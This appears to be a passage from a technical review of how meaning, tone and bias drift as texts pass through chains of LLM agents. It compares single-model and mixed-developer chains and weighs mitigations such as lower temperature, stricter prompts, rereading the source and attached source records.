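Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran a mixed chain with small models from five developers. They used statements that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts, and passed each one through Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, always in that order. Each model had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, although it received nothing to check the claim against. For comparison,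 each model also processed the same claims five times in a row by itself. An automatic classifier judged whether each version still meant the same as the original:

| Stage | Same meaning, single-model chains (average) | Same meaning, mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 93.5% (Qwen) |
| 2 | 68.9% | 90.3% (Gemma) |
| 3 | 65.8% | 79.3% (Llama) |
| 4 | 64.0% | 41.6% (Mistral) |
| 5 | 62.7% | 31.3% (Granite) |

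The mixed chain preserved half as many claims as the average single-model chain. By the last stage, 59% of the pieces of information in its texts had no support in the original claim, compared with 31% in the single-model chains. Most of the damage occurred when the text passed to Mistral. Cao and Dou caution that, because the order of the models was fixed, the results cannot show whether the cause was Mistral, its position in the chain, or the earlier changes to the text.

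Most of the damage in the single-model chains happened in the first rewrite. If later rewrites had damaged claims at the same rate, only 23% of the claims would have survived five stages, but 63% did. A model therefore seems to leave a claim mostly alone once it has put the claim into its own words. This may explain the mixed chain's result, because each model in that chain receives a text that it has not yet put into its own words.

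By a rough calculation, this could account for the whole gap. Qwen preserved 93.5% of the claims in its first rewrite, so the other four models must have averaged about 70% in theirs. If each model had lost the same share of claims in the mixed chain as in its own first rewrite, independently of the others, at most about 22% of the claims would have survived. In fact 31% did, so there is no need to assume that the models made one another worse.

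The comparison also understates how well an operator could do with a single model, because the operator could choose one that is better than average. Qwen's first rewrite was far better than the average, so a chain using only Qwen might have preserved many more than 63% of the claims. But Cao and Dou publish only the average of the five single-model chains.

### Order, pull and origin

When a chain mixes models, the last one tends to influence tone most, so it makes sense to end with the model whose own tone is closest to the desired one. The order matters less for facts.

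An operator can also give fewer turns to a model with a strong pull. If the model for each step is chosen at random, a model's influence on the average resting point is proportional to its pull times its share of the steps. For example, if model A removes 40% of the distance to its attractor per rewrite and model B removes 10%, A counts four times as much as B when they have equal shares. If B takes four steps for each of A's, they count equally, and the text settles on average halfway between their attractors, though it still jumps toward A's whenever A has a turn.

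Models sold under different brand names may be largely the same, as the nearly identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 suggest. Conversely, Hodel and West got a useful mix by training each copy of a single model on different articles. An operator should therefore ask suppliers which base model and training data they used, and compare the models' mistakes if the suppliers will not say.

### Measures that do not require a second developer

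Researchers have tested other ways of limiting drift, mostly in single-model chains. The table gives the results that they reported as numbers:

| Measure | What the researchers measured | Without the measure | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands more varied grammar | Periodicity of the wording | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text | Periodicity of the wording | 0.77 | 0.73 |
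| Inserting or deleting words in 5% of the text | Periodicity of the wording | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | Periodicity of the wording | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Passing on only a judgement, without the reasons | Drift in the later agents' judgements | 0.097 | 0.021 |
| Passing on a record of the source, single-model chains | Claims with the same meaning | 63% | 97% |
| Passing on a record of the source, mixed chain | Claims with the same meaning | 31% | 96% |

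These outcomes are on different scales, so the table cannot show which measure works best. Lower periodicity is also not always an improvement. A chain that alternates between two accurate wordings has high periodicity but loses no further meaning, and Wang and colleagues observed that models with higher periodicity tended to preserve more of the meaning.

The four periodicity results come from paraphrase experiments. Synonyms probably had little effect because the models already make such replacements. Swapping words disturbs sentence structure, which breaks the cycle more effectively but risks damaging the text. Part of each fall in periodicity may simply reflect the edits. If researchers change a different 5% of the text in every round, two versions will differ somewhat even when the model returns to exactly the same wording.

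Wang and colleagues also raised GPT-4o-mini's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random. The versions then differed more, but the two-step cycle remained, and even higher temperatures produced nonsense. They recommend generating several paraphrases at each step and picking one at random, which weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

Lower temperatures, which make a model's output less random, preserve facts better. Mohamed and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B translate 30 news articles into French and back 100 times at five temperatures. Accuracy fell fastest at the highest temperature and soon levelled off at the lowest. One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed the national anthems before a match. At the lowest temperature, the final version still reported this. At 0.75, it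 described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1.0 it mentioned only unspecified "incidents". But Geng and colleagues found that low temperatures also make exact repetition more likely, so an operator has to choose between protecting facts and avoiding repetition.

Mohamed and colleagues also compared three prompts and found that stricter ones preserved accuracy better. The simplest asked only for a translation, the standard one asked the model to preserve all the meaning, and the strictest also forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail. This test again covered only Llama and 30 articles, and the researchers show the results only as curves.

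A prompt that demands variety may work against this safeguard. In a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 BuzzFeed articles in one style after another, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. The share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment had no comparison group with a constant style, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from changing styles.

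### Going back to the source

A chain can also let every model see the original material. Hsu and colleagues tested this in chains of three agents that each read the official evidence on a recall. The first agent also read ten social media comments, most of them in favour of the recall. These comments moved its judgement by 0.171 toward removal. The second and third agents did not see the comments, but they received the previous agent's judgement and reasons. By the third agent, the shift had fallen to 0.078, less than half its original size.

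The shift also shrank when all three agents ran on the same model, so this protection does not depend on mixing. In the second and third steps, the shift averaged 0.116 in single-model chains and 0.079 in mixed ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.023 to 0.098, so mixing may have no benefit here or a considerable one. When an agent received a judgement that differed from its own reading of the evidence, it copied that judgement 76% of the time if the sender was the same model and 53% of the time if the sender was a different one, which favours mixing.

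Rereading the evidence protects a chain against bias that enters along the way, but not against bias that the models bring with them. Hsu and colleagues found that agents who reread the evidence moved back toward the view they would have formed from it alone, but all three models leaned against the recalls. Withholding the previous agent's reasons reduced the drift further, but this only works when agents pass on judgements. It can't be done in a chain of rewrites, where agents pass on only the text.

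Cao and Dou's second set of chains passed along a record of each claim's source, evidence and history with the claim itself. Nearly all the claims then kept their meaning, and the gap between mixed and single-model chains almost disappeared. The record may not fully explain the improvement, because it also changed the task from writing a summary to filling in a form. In the first three stages of the mixed chain, every claim kept its meaning and the measured drift was zero, which suggests that the models copied the text. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports a similar benefit, as errors spread less in chains that preserved more of the intermediate information.

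A human reviewer needs the original text as much as a model does. In Zeng's chains, a program replaced a name and nothing in the message showed the change, so a person reading only the latest version could not have noticed it either. Reading the agents' reasons may not be enough to detect a shift. When Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for arguments that the first agent had borrowed from the comments, it found one in only 4.9% of the reasons, yet judgements whose reasons contained no borrowed argument had still shifted by 0.147. A reviewer would learn more by giving the evidence to a fresh copy of the model and comparing its judgement with the chain's. None of these experiments tested human reviewers, so they do not show how much drift people would catch.

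### A test that an operator could run

An operator can find out with fairly little effort whether a mix of models would help with a particular task. The first step is to decide what counts as acceptable. For some properties, such as the reading level of a public leaflet, this is a fixed range. For others, such as the tone of complaints, the text should stay close to the original, so the operator should measure how far it has changed. A chain that made every complaint moderately polite would fail this test, even if moderate politeness seemed harmless.

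The next step is to run each model alone, using the chain's actual instruction and number of steps, and widely varied starting texts. These runs show where each model's attractor is and how strong it is. The operator should also plot the individual texts, since an average can hide two clusters.

If one model settles inside the acceptable range, the operator can use it alone. If all the models settle on the same side of the range, a mix will probably settle there too, and a different instruction is a better remedy. A mix is worth trying if some models settle on one side of the range and some on the other.

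As an invented example, suppose that a leaflet should suit readers with 8 to 10 years of schooling. Model A alone brings texts toward a level of 12 and model B toward 7, and each rewrite removes half of the remaining distance. After four rewrites, a very easy text and a very difficult one end at these levels:

| Chain | Text that starts at 4 | Text that starts at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 11.5 | 12.3 |
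| B alone | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| A, B, A, B | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| B, A, B, A | 9.9 | 10.7 |

Only the chain that ends with B brings both texts into the range. A third model with the same pull that settled at 9 would make the mix unnecessary, because four rewrites by that model alone would bring both texts into the range, at 8.7 and 9.4.

Real models may not follow the formula, so the operator still has to test the mix, in several orders and with the same number of steps as the single-model chains. The operator should compare the mix with the best single model, because the average includes models that nobody would choose and is too easy to beat. The most useful measure is the share of texts that end in the acceptable range, together with a count of the facts they keep. Without the count, an operator might adopt a mix that fixes a leaflet's reading level but drops its opening hours.

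A small advantage for one order of models may be due to chance. If 80 of 100 texts fall in range, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Trying many orders makes it more likely that the best result is due to luck, so the operator should test the best order again on new texts.

### What a mix costs

Mixing models makes errors harder to trace. Cao and Dou note that after several agents have handled a claim, it is difficult to tell whether a detail came from an earlier agent or was added by a later one. In a single-model chain, the operator knows which developer's model made the error. Saving every intermediate version solves much of this problem, though someone has to search the versions after an error.

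Using more suppliers also means more model updates to track. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that a new version of one model can change how a whole group of agents behaves, and recommends retesting any updated agent. If four developers each release three updates a year, the operator has to repeat the test twelve times a year instead of the three needed with one developer.

Developers also train their models to different standards, and an evenly mixed chain relies on the weaker ones as much as the stronger ones. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, the comments in favour of recall moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.07. If the models took turns reading such material, the average shift would be about 0.17. An operator could reduce it by always giving that job to Gemini, though Hsu and colleagues tested only one political topic and the ranking may differ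 on others.

A safeguard that every model has to maintain is also only as reliable as the weakest model in the chain. In Cao and Dou's mixed chain, four of the five models passed on the source record correctly at least 99.6% of the time, but Mistral did so only 64.6% of the time. An operator could avoid this by having an ordinary program store the record and attach it to each message, so that no model has to copy it.
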